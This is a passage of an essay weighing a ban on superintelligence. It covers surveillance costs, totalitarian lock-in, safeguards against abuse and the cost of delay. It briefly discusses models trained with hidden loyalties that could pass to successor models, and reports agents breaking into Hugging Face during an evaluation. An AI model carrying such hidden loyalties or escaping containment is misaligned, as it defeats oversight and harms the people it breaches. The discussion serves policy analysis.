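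If ordinary people could easily cause mass destruction, governments would have to stop them beforehand, because the threat of punishment does not deter everyone. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which is over 8,300 people in a world of 8.3 billion. To show what prevention might take, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI classifies each wearer's activity and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them.

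Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world economic output. For today's population that is about $1.2 trillion, somewhat less than half of world military spending. It would not need many staff either. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year and an officer spent five minutes on each alarm, about 400,000 officers could handle them. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. At that ratio, watching the whole world would take more than 45 million people.

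A ban on superintelligence would not need such a system as long as dangerous training requires enormous numbers of chips. Bostrom calls restricting access to materials a great way to reduce some threats, but says it fails when the ingredients are already everywhere. AI chips are scarce now, but as training gets cheaper, dangerous AI will become more like his hypothetical bomb made of glass and batteries.

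At that point AI would be harder to police than bombs in one respect, because somebody could build an unaligned superintelligence while hoping to cure cancer. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, which is a reasonable point about bombs and pathogens. With AI, the police would also have to stop everyone who was too optimistic about their own system.

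Bostrom does not recommend the Panopticon, and he gives no overall verdict on whether the benefits of such powers outweigh the dangers. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another critique, called his plan a one-size-fits-all antidote. When a reader objected, its author conceded that Bostrom presents only one consideration in favour of the plan. Bostrom also warns that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on all aspects of life. In his view, a world government would be a single point of failure, because a pernicious ideology that captured it might never permit experiments that could reveal a better way to govern. He adds that even a surveillance system kept in reserve would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government might switch on.

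Bostrom still sees a case for starting early. Such a system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. A careful project begun in calm times might also prevent a cruder one in a crisis. But he notes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower dominant enough to impose order on everyone else would suffice, so little about freedom follows from the hypothesis alone.

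### Why totalitarian states have not lasted

The main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, China let people resume relatively normal lives and moved towards a market economy. In a 2005 post on the economics site Econlib, Caplan asks whether these regimes were short-lived by luck or because of something inherent in them.

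Caplan thinks a regime's central difficulty is succession, because it lasts only if each new leader believes in it as firmly as the last. It could protect future leaders' beliefs by isolating them from the outside world, but then it would fall dangerously behind freer rivals. If it exposes them to the outside world to keep up, some of them lose faith. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate everyone without falling behind. He therefore sees two great dangers: any technology that helps solve the succession problem, and movement towards world government.

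Ilya Somin, a law professor, similarly argues on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that a global totalitarian regime would face no foreign army and that its subjects would have no example of a freer society. He nevertheless guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two is far below 50%, even if a world government forms.

On Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. In the chapter itself, he lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never falls, and raised it to 25% if it falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, the three figures together would imply about a 20% chance of a single world government. His estimates are guesses, as he says, but they show how much his worry depends on whether independent countries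 survive.

Others consider the danger much smaller. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, rates it as less urgent than some other catastrophes because several unlikely things would all have to happen. Its illustrative figures are a 10% chance that AI gives someone a decisive advantage, a 3% chance that a totalitarian state is the one to get it, and a 1% chance that this state can keep power forever. Multiplied together, they give about one chance in 30,000. The 3% leaves out ordinary dictatorships, which could use the same technology, and the 1% depends on what AI could do for a regime that already had power.

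### How AI could make a regime last

For years the idea that AI could freeze a society in place had little detailed support. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, whose author relies on the idea in his wider argument, admitted that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman published such a report, which concluded that with AGI an institution could probably pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

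Human institutions drift because people die and their successors interpret the rules differently or want something else. An AI's goals are stored in digital form, so a regime could keep many copies, compare them regularly and repair any that had changed. With three copies, a majority vote gives the wrong value for a bit only if at least two have the same error. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error in that bit between checks, the result is wrong about three times in a trillion. When a new situation arose, the regime could consult a stored AI that understood its founders' intentions. It could also staff its police and army with copies that shared those intentions. This would solve Caplan's succession problem. The regime would still need enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger, and copies in many places to survive local disasters.

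If Finnveden and his co-authors are right, the 1% in the 80,000 Hours calculation is probably much too low. Raising it to 50% would increase the overall chance from one in 30,000 to about one in 670.

However, the argument assumes that somebody has built an AGI that reliably does what its owners want. A ban that everyone obeyed would deny the enforcers this technology too. They could use today's AI for surveillance, but they would still need human generals, judges and engineers, and their leaders would still grow old. This kind of lock-in is therefore a danger mainly if the enforcers secretly exempt themselves from the ban, or if only they are able to build superintelligence when it ends.

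### Whom the enforcers would have to watch

As methods improve, the smallest dangerous project shrinks, and a ban has to intrude further on ordinary life to prevent it. The table assumes that a violator needs 300,000 chips today, as in the estimate for the hardwired pause, and shows how many years it would take for smaller numbers of chips to be enough if the requirement falls by a factor of 1.4, 3 or 10 each year.

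| Chips a violator needs | What enforcers have to watch | 1.4× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | Chip factories and the largest data centres | Now | Now | Now |
| 10,000 | Smaller data centres, cloud customers and chip sales | 10 years | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000 | Researchers and engineers who could run a hidden site | 17 years | 5.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 16 | Small firms, university departments and private workshops | 29 years | 9.0 years | 4.3 years |
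| 1 | Anyone with a powerful home computer | 37 years | 11.5 years | 5.5 years |

At first, officials would inspect a few hundred companies and sites, much as they already inspect banks and nuclear plants, and hardly any private citizen would notice. Small clusters would be harder to police, because officials would have to search buildings whose owners had probably done nothing wrong. Once officials could no longer find sites through records, they would have to rely on interviews and informants, and anyone with the relevant skills would come under suspicion. In the last stage, governments would need software or locks on every capable computer in the world.

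Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee who writes in a personal capacity and broadly favours restraint, already finds chip controls somewhat scary. He thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms would quickly become much scarier. He therefore thinks controls on compute could probably support a pause of a few years, and perhaps decently longer, but has serious doubts about a pause of several decades.

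The MIRI draft restricts research from the start, which brings the third stage forward. This takes freedom from the people it affects, but it may protect everyone else's. If the restrictions slowed the yearly fall in the computing power needed from threefold to 1.4-fold, a single chip would be enough in about 37 years instead of 11. A ban that leaves research alone to protect liberty may therefore extend to home computers much sooner.

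Governments could also loosen or end the ban if it became too intrusive. But officials who believed that one hidden project could kill everyone would have a reason to accept almost any extra search, and each new power would look like a small addition to those they already had. Carlsmith warns that power could become more concentrated during a pause, even while safety research improved.

### Does a race concentrate power more than a ban?

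Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the comparison with totalitarianism is exaggerated. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on their book's website, points out that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Restricting one research programme would greatly change the AI industry but add little to what states already regulate. They also want the treaty to forbid governments from building superintelligence, so the ban would not give states the technology.

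They accept that the ban can stay unobtrusive only if it starts soon. If chips and algorithms keep improving, they write, people may be able to do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop in perhaps ten years, which is close to the table's threefold column. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they would also rather not keep the monitoring forever, even if it could work without tyranny, because they want humanity's descendants to be free to become whatever they wish.

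The nuclear comparison works well for the early years. Inspectors have visited reactors and enrichment plants for decades without monitoring ordinary people. Nuclear weapons did concentrate power, though. The historian Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the atomic bomb greatly increased the power of the American presidency, because one person could order its use and it brought a permanent system of military secrecy. But that power came from having the weapon, so this is at least as much an argument against racing to build superintelligence as against banning it.

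Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think it creates less such risk than the current trajectory. Governments could use advanced AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression, and these dangers grow as AI improves. Scher and colleagues add that people who do not worry about misalignment may therefore still support a halt.

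Research on AI-enabled coups gives this argument some weight. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government sent tanks into Moscow, but elite units did not storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse. They worry that leaders could make military or government AI systems personally loyal to themselves. Someone working for an AI developer could also train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to the models it helps to build. And a small group could keep for itself AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

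An AI race makes permanent authoritarian rule easier to establish, because it pushes a few organisations to build very capable systems quickly and keep the best ones secret. A ban that stopped AI development early would block most of the abilities needed for such rule. But the ban could make the danger of exclusive access worse if one authority kept the only advanced AI, for safety research or enforcement.

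Critics fear that a ban would tend to produce such an authority. The policy writer Dean Ball seems to suggest that restraint implies centralisation, because researchers have to build AI to learn how to make it safe. Carlsmith replies that he does not think this holds within one country. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers compete under its rules. An AI regulator could likewise approve or refuse new models without owning one. It could still abuse its power to refuse, as some suspected when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 under an unpublished order.

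Between countries, the same arrangement is much harder to set up. Before allowing a new model, an international regulator would need to examine the developer's methods. The United States would fear that Chinese staff would pass its secrets to a hidden Chinese project, and China would fear the reverse. Countries could solve this by sharing everything in a single joint project, or by letting one country become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Either way, the body that decides what others may build would also have the best AI. Carlsmith names this as one of his central concerns about restraint, even if the dominant country or coalition were democratic.

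A ban could also lead to authoritarian rule even if its enforcers never abuse their power. If democracies restrain their companies and a dictatorship does not, or if a pause gives a dictatorship time to catch up, the dictatorship may be the one to build the AI that determines who rules. Carlsmith thinks advocates of AI safety have been too unwilling to acknowledge this trade-off.

| Arrangement | Who has the most capable AI | Who could resist them | Most likely route to permanent rule |
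|---|---|---|---|
| A race | A few companies in two countries, and their governments | Rivals, until one gets far ahead | The winner, or a group inside it, uses its AI to seize power |
| A treaty that freezes development but leaves existing AI with many owners | The same companies, with models that stop improving | Rivals, courts, voters and other members of the treaty | Surveillance powers spread beyond AI, or one government cheats |
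| A single joint project | One international body | Mainly its own members | A faction captures the body |
| A ban that one state imposes | That state | Its own citizens and institutions | Its government stops answering to them |

The second arrangement divides power most widely and is closest to what Scher and colleagues propose. Its governing council would not run its own AI project. But a host government could seize the chips in the monitored sites it hosts, and one of the two governments that set the rules for everyone else would be authoritarian.

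### What each side has to assume

Suppose a ban lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by *c* percentage points and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by *r* points. Let *w* be how bad the tyranny is compared with the catastrophe, where 1 means equally bad. Leaving aside the benefits of AI that people would lose by waiting, the ban is worthwhile if

c > w × r

With *c* = 10 and *w* = 1, a ban that makes a single world government 10 points more likely has an *r* of about 2.5 on Caplan's figures of 25% and 0.1%, so it is clearly worthwhile. If the ban could work only under a world government, the chance of lasting totalitarianism would rise from his overall 5% to 25%. That would make *r* 20, and the ban would be a mistake unless the tyranny were less than half as bad as the catastrophe. If the race itself is more likely than the ban to end in tyranny, *r* is negative and concern for liberty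 favours the ban. Caplan's figures cover a thousand years and predate modern AI, so only the comparison matters here.

Much of the disagreement is about *c*. Caplan warned that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the rationale for a world government. In the same 2008 post, he wrote that only nuclear war gave him pause among the catastrophes covered in the book containing his chapter. He therefore put the benefit of a ban close to zero, which would make even a small risk of tyranny too much. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone, so they would accept almost any *r*. Most people who put the danger somewhere in between have to consider both sides of the inequality.

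The critics also have to assume that enforcement requires general surveillance or a single authority. A ban that covers large data centres and chip factories requires neither, and inspectors can check those sites without watching the public. The assumption becomes true if the ban lasts until small groups can train dangerous models, which the table suggests they could do within about a decade unless research slows sharply.

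Scher and colleagues' argument depends on the race ending with somebody, human or AI, in control of everything. If several companies and countries stayed roughly level for decades, power would remain divided, and a ban might be the greater threat to liberty. That outcome seems less likely if AI systems can rapidly improve their successors, because even a small lead could then grow very large. The weakest premise in the case for a ban is that governments would obey it themselves. A government that cheated, as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons, would have both the surveillance powers and the forbidden technology.

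### Safeguards against abuse

Bostrom's argument supports only the ability to suppress activities that a very large supermajority strongly opposes, which might include building unaligned superintelligence. A treaty could limit what officials may look for and forbid them to use anything they found for other purposes. However, laws do not always keep such powers narrow. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let American investigators demand records relevant to terrorism cases. The government secretly used it to collect the phone records of millions of people, most of whom had no connection with terrorism. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed this in 2013, and an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised it.

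Section 215 also had an expiry date. Congress extended it several times, at first with little public knowledge of how the government was using it, and let it lapse in 2020 after nearly two decades. Carlsmith suggests similar clauses to keep the institutions of a ban from entrenching themselves, but a ban that ends too early could be fatal. If members had to renew it every five years and each renewal had a 90% chance of passing, the ban would have a 59% chance of lasting thirty years. Separate expiry dates for the two kinds of power would probably be better. Limits on chips could run for a long time, while powers to question researchers or search homes could end after a year or two unless legislatures renewed them in public.

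Dividing control among several bodies makes abuse harder, but it can also obstruct legitimate enforcement. For example, suppose each body has a 10% chance of approving an abusive request and a 10% chance of blocking a legitimate one, independently of the others.

| Who must approve | Chance that an abusive request succeeds | Chance that a proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 10% |
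| Both of two bodies | 1% | 19% |
| Three of five bodies | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five bodies | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority of five bodies is far better than a single body at both preventing abuse and approving proper requests. A council of two that needs consensus, like the one in the MIRI draft, prevents abuse almost as well as a majority of five but blocks about 20% of proper requests. The majority's advantage shrinks if the bodies are not really independent, for instance if one superpower can pressure three of the five. Carlsmith also suggests transparency requirements, which would help outsiders notice such pressure.

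Inspecting machines is also safer than inspecting people. Carlsmith cites Aguirre's proposed hardware controls, which include checks on a chip's location, limits on which other chips it can connect to, and proof of what training it has done. With the right design, inspectors would learn that a chip had kept the rules without seeing its owner's data. Bostrom's "structured transparency" applies the same principle to surveillance generally. Several independent parties would have to consent before the system ran, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental technical barrier, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. Researchers have at least built prototypes of some of the parts needed for chips. An equivalent for interrogating researchers is much harder to imagine, because an interviewer cannot learn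 whether somebody has a forbidden idea without asking about their ideas.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, go furthest in trying to monitor without a central authority. They distinguish top-down surveillance, which tends to lead to abuse; mutual surveillance, in which citizens also watch the authorities and everyone loses privacy; and a decentralised network of automatic monitors, which would reveal nothing to anyone unless it detected something that met criteria agreed in advance. They wrote mainly about biological weapons and nanotechnology, but the idea suits data centres well. A device on the cables between servers could alert every party to the treaty at once, but only if traffic exceeded the level that permitted work needs.

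Peterson and colleagues describe an early attempt to build privacy protections into surveillance. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, started a programme called Thinthread that filtered and encrypted the data it collected about individuals. Analysts could read a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to connect the target with serious crime. The agency cancelled Thinthread just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked these protections. The protections were apparently technically feasible, but officials can remove such safeguards as easily as they can install them, so Peterson and colleagues want the design to be public and all parties to deploy it simultaneously.

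Their proposal has two large weaknesses. The monitors would have to run on computers that nobody could hack, and most existing software is far from that secure. Peterson and colleagues also want the network to act against violators and faulty monitors by itself, with an effective monopoly of force. This removes the risk of corrupt officials, but people might be unable to switch the system off if its rules turned out to be wrong.

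They admit that they cannot solve a further problem: whoever finished such a system first could attack before its rivals were ready, and fear of this would give everyone a reason to strike early. A ban could avoid most of this danger if the network only raised alarms and left governments to decide what to do, because cable monitors can't be used as weapons. But governments would then be slower to act, and once a few chips were enough to build a dangerous AI, they might have only days to respond.

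## What is lost if superintelligence is built late or never?

Even if nobody abused a ban, people who died during it would miss the benefits an aligned superintelligence might bring, such as cures for most diseases, slower or reversed ageing and a much richer world. The loss depends mainly on how long the ban lasts. A delay of a few years would deprive a small share of the people now alive of their chance at these benefits, and a delay of decades would deprive a large share. Permanent abstention would deprive every later generation of that chance too.

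### A delay of a few years

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. Suppose that only people now alive count, that an aligned superintelligence would end these deaths, and that an unaligned one would kill everybody. Waiting a year then saves lives on average only if it cuts the risk of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If a year of safety research lowered that risk from 20% to 15%, waiting would save 400 million lives on average, while about 60 million people would die during the year. Carlsmith, who uses the same death rate, thinks researchers could easily cut the risk by more than 0.75 points a year for some years, though maybe not for decades.

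The threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.75 points |
| Superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| Superintelligence would still have a 50% chance of killing everyone after the wait | 0.38 points |
| Only healthy 20-year-olds count | About 0.07 points |
| Only 85-year-olds count | About 9 points |

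A high chance of failure lowers the threshold because many people who die while waiting would have died in the failed attempt anyway. The last two rows show that no single date suits everyone.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life instead of deaths. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Building it immediately would then give people a higher life expectancy than never building it, as long as the risk of universal death was below 1 − 40/1400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

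The choice changes when people can also wait. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here *p* is the risk that everyone dies if developers launch superintelligence today, *r* is the yearly rate at which safety research reduces that risk, *m₀* is the present death rate, and *m₁* is the death rate after launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately.

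Bostrom sets the annual death rate, *m₀*, at 2.5%, which matches an average of 40 remaining years of life. But the world's population is young, so the actual rate is 0.75% and will rise only as today's people age. His model therefore overstates the loss from a short delay about threefold. If the risk from building superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8 months at his death rate and 11 years at the actual one.

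Bostrom's other adjustments mostly matter less. Valuing each year of life 3% less than the year before lengthens the 8-month delay to about 2.6 years. Aversion to risk also favours waiting, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. The view that a life is complete at about seventy favours a later launch. He rejects that view and cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

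Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would move quickly until they had a sufficiently capable system, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because he expects safety research to go fastest when researchers can study the system itself. Most proposed bans would stop development well before that point. Bostrom's plan works only if the system stays contained while people study it. Containment can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

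In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what people want, and never asks for their consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not call counting only existing people the correct stance, though it may be part of a fuller view.

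### Counting people who do not exist yet

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10^13 stars and could support 10^23 people at a time. By that estimate, each second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that speed should not be the priority.

Galaxies last for billions of years, so a long delay wastes only a small part of what they offer, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the total, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction. Bostrom concluded that cutting that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a ten-millionth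 of a percentage point, a threshold several million times lower than the one for a delay to benefit people now alive.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects that almost nobody would accept devastating losses over the coming decades for benefits calculated over a billion years, since nobody can predict consequences that far ahead. That is a good reason to distrust exact estimates of how much present loss those benefits justify, but the argument for caution depends only on the weaker claim that extinction this century would be a great loss to future people.

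A more modest approach is to consider only whether humanity survives. An aligned superintelligence might help prevent dangers besides AI, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Carlsmith assumes these other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe a year, or about 10% over a century. If superintelligence removed that risk, a year's delay would reduce the total risk only if it cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. The delay would have to cut it by more if existing AI made it easier to create a pandemic in the meantime, and by less if superintelligence brought new dangers of its own.

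This approach does not require certainty. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. The table below applies Bostrom's formula to both approaches. The yearly fall is a percentage of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall from 20% leaves 18%.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay for people now alive, 2.5% death rate | Best delay for people now alive, 0.75% death rate | Best delay for humanity's survival, 0.1% yearly risk |
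|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | None | None | 72 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 2% | None | 35 years | 117 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 20 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years | 8 years |

For people now alive, the best estimate for a long delay lies between the results for the two death rates, because today's population will age. Faster progress in safety research usually shortens the best delay because researchers finish sooner. But if progress is slow, waiting can be barely worthwhile or pointless for people now alive, since many would die before the research reduced the risk much. Speeding up slow progress can therefore lengthen the best delay. At a 20% risk and the 2.5% death rate, raising the yearly fall in risk from 10% to 50% lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years.

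### What a ban would leave in place

These calculations assume that AI brings no benefits before superintelligence, but most proposed bans would keep existing models. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says chatbots and self-driving cars could stay, and supports exemptions for medical AI that isn't dangerously general. It concedes that people would miss out on the benefits of somewhat smarter AI. What stayed legal would also depend on what inspectors could check, so better verification would let a ban preserve more of AI's benefits.

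The campaign group ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence but not data centres. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* points to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and to the use of AI agents in mathematics and programming. Aguirre (2023) argues in *Close the Gates* that systems short of superhuman general AI could provide nearly all the benefits people want. Carlsmith expects harder trade-offs. A narrow model can predict a protein's shape, but designing, running and interpreting a long series of experiments takes the kind of general ability that a ban would hold back.

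The training limit could also affect narrow tools. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, which is about the MIRI draft's limit, so its successors would probably need an exemption. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up beneficial AI.

Much of the value of existing models is still to come. The economist Michael Spence argues that the returns on today's AI investment depend on businesses throughout the economy adopting AI, not only on more powerful models. Nobody seems to know how the value divides between adoption and new models. Charlie Guthmann asked this in *How much benefit does a pause pace cost us* (September 2026) and said he had not seen a great analysis.

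### The cost to the economy

Companies have invested heavily in the expectation that AI will keep improving. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* puts spending by the largest data centre builders at around $800 billion in 2026. *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026), an investor's model, estimates how shares would react if an international agency sharply limited AI development for two years from 2028. In the model, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately falls 28% and is still down 18% after a year. Frontier laboratories initially lose 69% of their value, while companies outside AI lose 12% and recover almost completely within a year.

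The length of the pause hardly matters in this model, since a four-year pause causes an immediate fall of only 30%. The assumptions about how much growth depends on AI, and how much of AI's value depends on new training, matter more, and changing them gives falls between 19% and 36%. The model also assumes that investors in 2028 expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040, and they would have less to lose if they expected slower growth.

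A fall in share prices does not reduce output by the same percentage. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that a 20% drop in the S&P 500 would cut American GDP by about 1%, mainly because wealthier households would spend less. At the same ratio, a 28% drop would cut GDP by about 1.4%.

Lower investment would add to the damage, but economists disagree about how much. The Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh makes the claim in the title of IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres*. However, much of the money is spent on imported chips, which do not count towards American output. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy* cites an estimate that computer spending contributed 1.7 percentage points to growth of about 2% in the first quarter of 2026, but only 0.4 after subtracting imports. Axios' *Imports mute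 AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve estimate of 0.73 points for AI spending more broadly. Some workers and money would also move to other uses. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that the boom is drawing construction workers away from other projects.

If a ban cost the United States 3% of a year's output, the loss would be about $930 billion. American regulators value preventing one death at around $13 million, so by their standard that loss equals about 72,000 lives, or 0.02% of the population. A ban would therefore be worth a recession of that size if it cut the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.02 percentage points. Such a recession would be a serious political obstacle but a weak argument against a ban, unless the risk from AI is tiny. The growth that would be lost in later decades matters much more.

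### A delay of decades

About 2 billion of the people now alive, roughly a quarter, will die over the next thirty years. If superintelligence would have saved them, even a thirty-year ban that removed all danger from AI would benefit people alive today only if the risk of disaster without the ban was above about 25%. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want decades to raise human intelligence through biotechnology, put the risk well above that level because they consider disaster nearly certain. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would need to care about future generations to support such a long wait.

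The economic loss could also be enormous. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares a pause now to pausing electricity in 1880, and cites simple models in which AI that replaces human labour raises growth tenfold or more. An economy growing at 2% a year is 1.8 times as large after thirty years, while one growing at 20% is 237 times as large. However, Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) observes that none of the great innovations of the last 150 years changed America's long-run growth rate of about 2%. A ban might still be expensive, because the economy may have needed all of those innovations to keep growing at 2%.

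Researchers are also likely to learn less from each extra year of waiting than from the one before. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, learning reduces a laboratory's risk at a constant percentage rate, so less risk remains for later research to remove. If the reduction is 5% a month, a one-year pause is equivalent to 9 months of learning at the initial pace, a five-year pause to 19 months, and a thirty-year pause to only 20.

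Better medicine would make a long ban easier to justify, and narrow medical AI could help provide it. Bostrom considers a world that expects to slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. People there could wait 50 years with a lower risk of dying than people today face over 10 years.

### Never

Never building superintelligence would avoid its dangers but not other threats to human survival. If those threats carried a combined extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving the next thousand years. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone on Earth lives comfortably, so by his standard a permanent ban could be nearly as bad as extinction.

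Suppose permanent stagnation were as bad as extinction, and a ban that people eventually lifted would cut the risk from superintelligence from 20% to 5%. The ban would then be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent was below about 16%. If it cut the risk from 50% to 10%, the limit would be about 44%. People who see great value in an ordinary human future on Earth could accept a higher chance of a permanent ban, since they would not consider stagnation as bad as extinction.

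Bostrom describes how a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades and kept postponing its end. Carlsmith warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety before lifting a ban, because each further year carries risks too. The 2025 superintelligence statement requires broad scientific consensus and strong public support, which could be a similarly high bar. The ban would be even harder to end if the regime enforcing it became locked in. But a ban that fails within a decade or two because training gets cheaper cannot cause permanent stagnation.

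Leading advocates of a ban on superintelligence agree that the ban should end one day. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects as false the choice between racing ahead and letting civilisation fade out on a single planet. It proposes reaching the stars by a slower route, in which more capable people eventually build smarter minds.

Others think that superintelligence may never be safe to build. In the Scientific American opinion article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Tamlyn Hunt argues that the problem of controlling it has no solution. Hunt draws on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that people cannot fully understand or predict such a system, so no safeguard is certain to work. Yampolskiy still thinks research might raise the chance of success from 1% to perhaps 2%. At 2%, never building it is better even by Bostrom's simple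 calculation, because a 2% chance of 1,400 more years of life is worth 28 years, less than the 40 that people already expect.

But the lack of a guarantee does not show that the chance of success must stay that low. Surgeons cannot guarantee success either, and patients decide based on the odds. The case for never building superintelligence is stronger for particular designs, such as one its makers could neither test nor shut down, than for every system people might build in the next thousand years.
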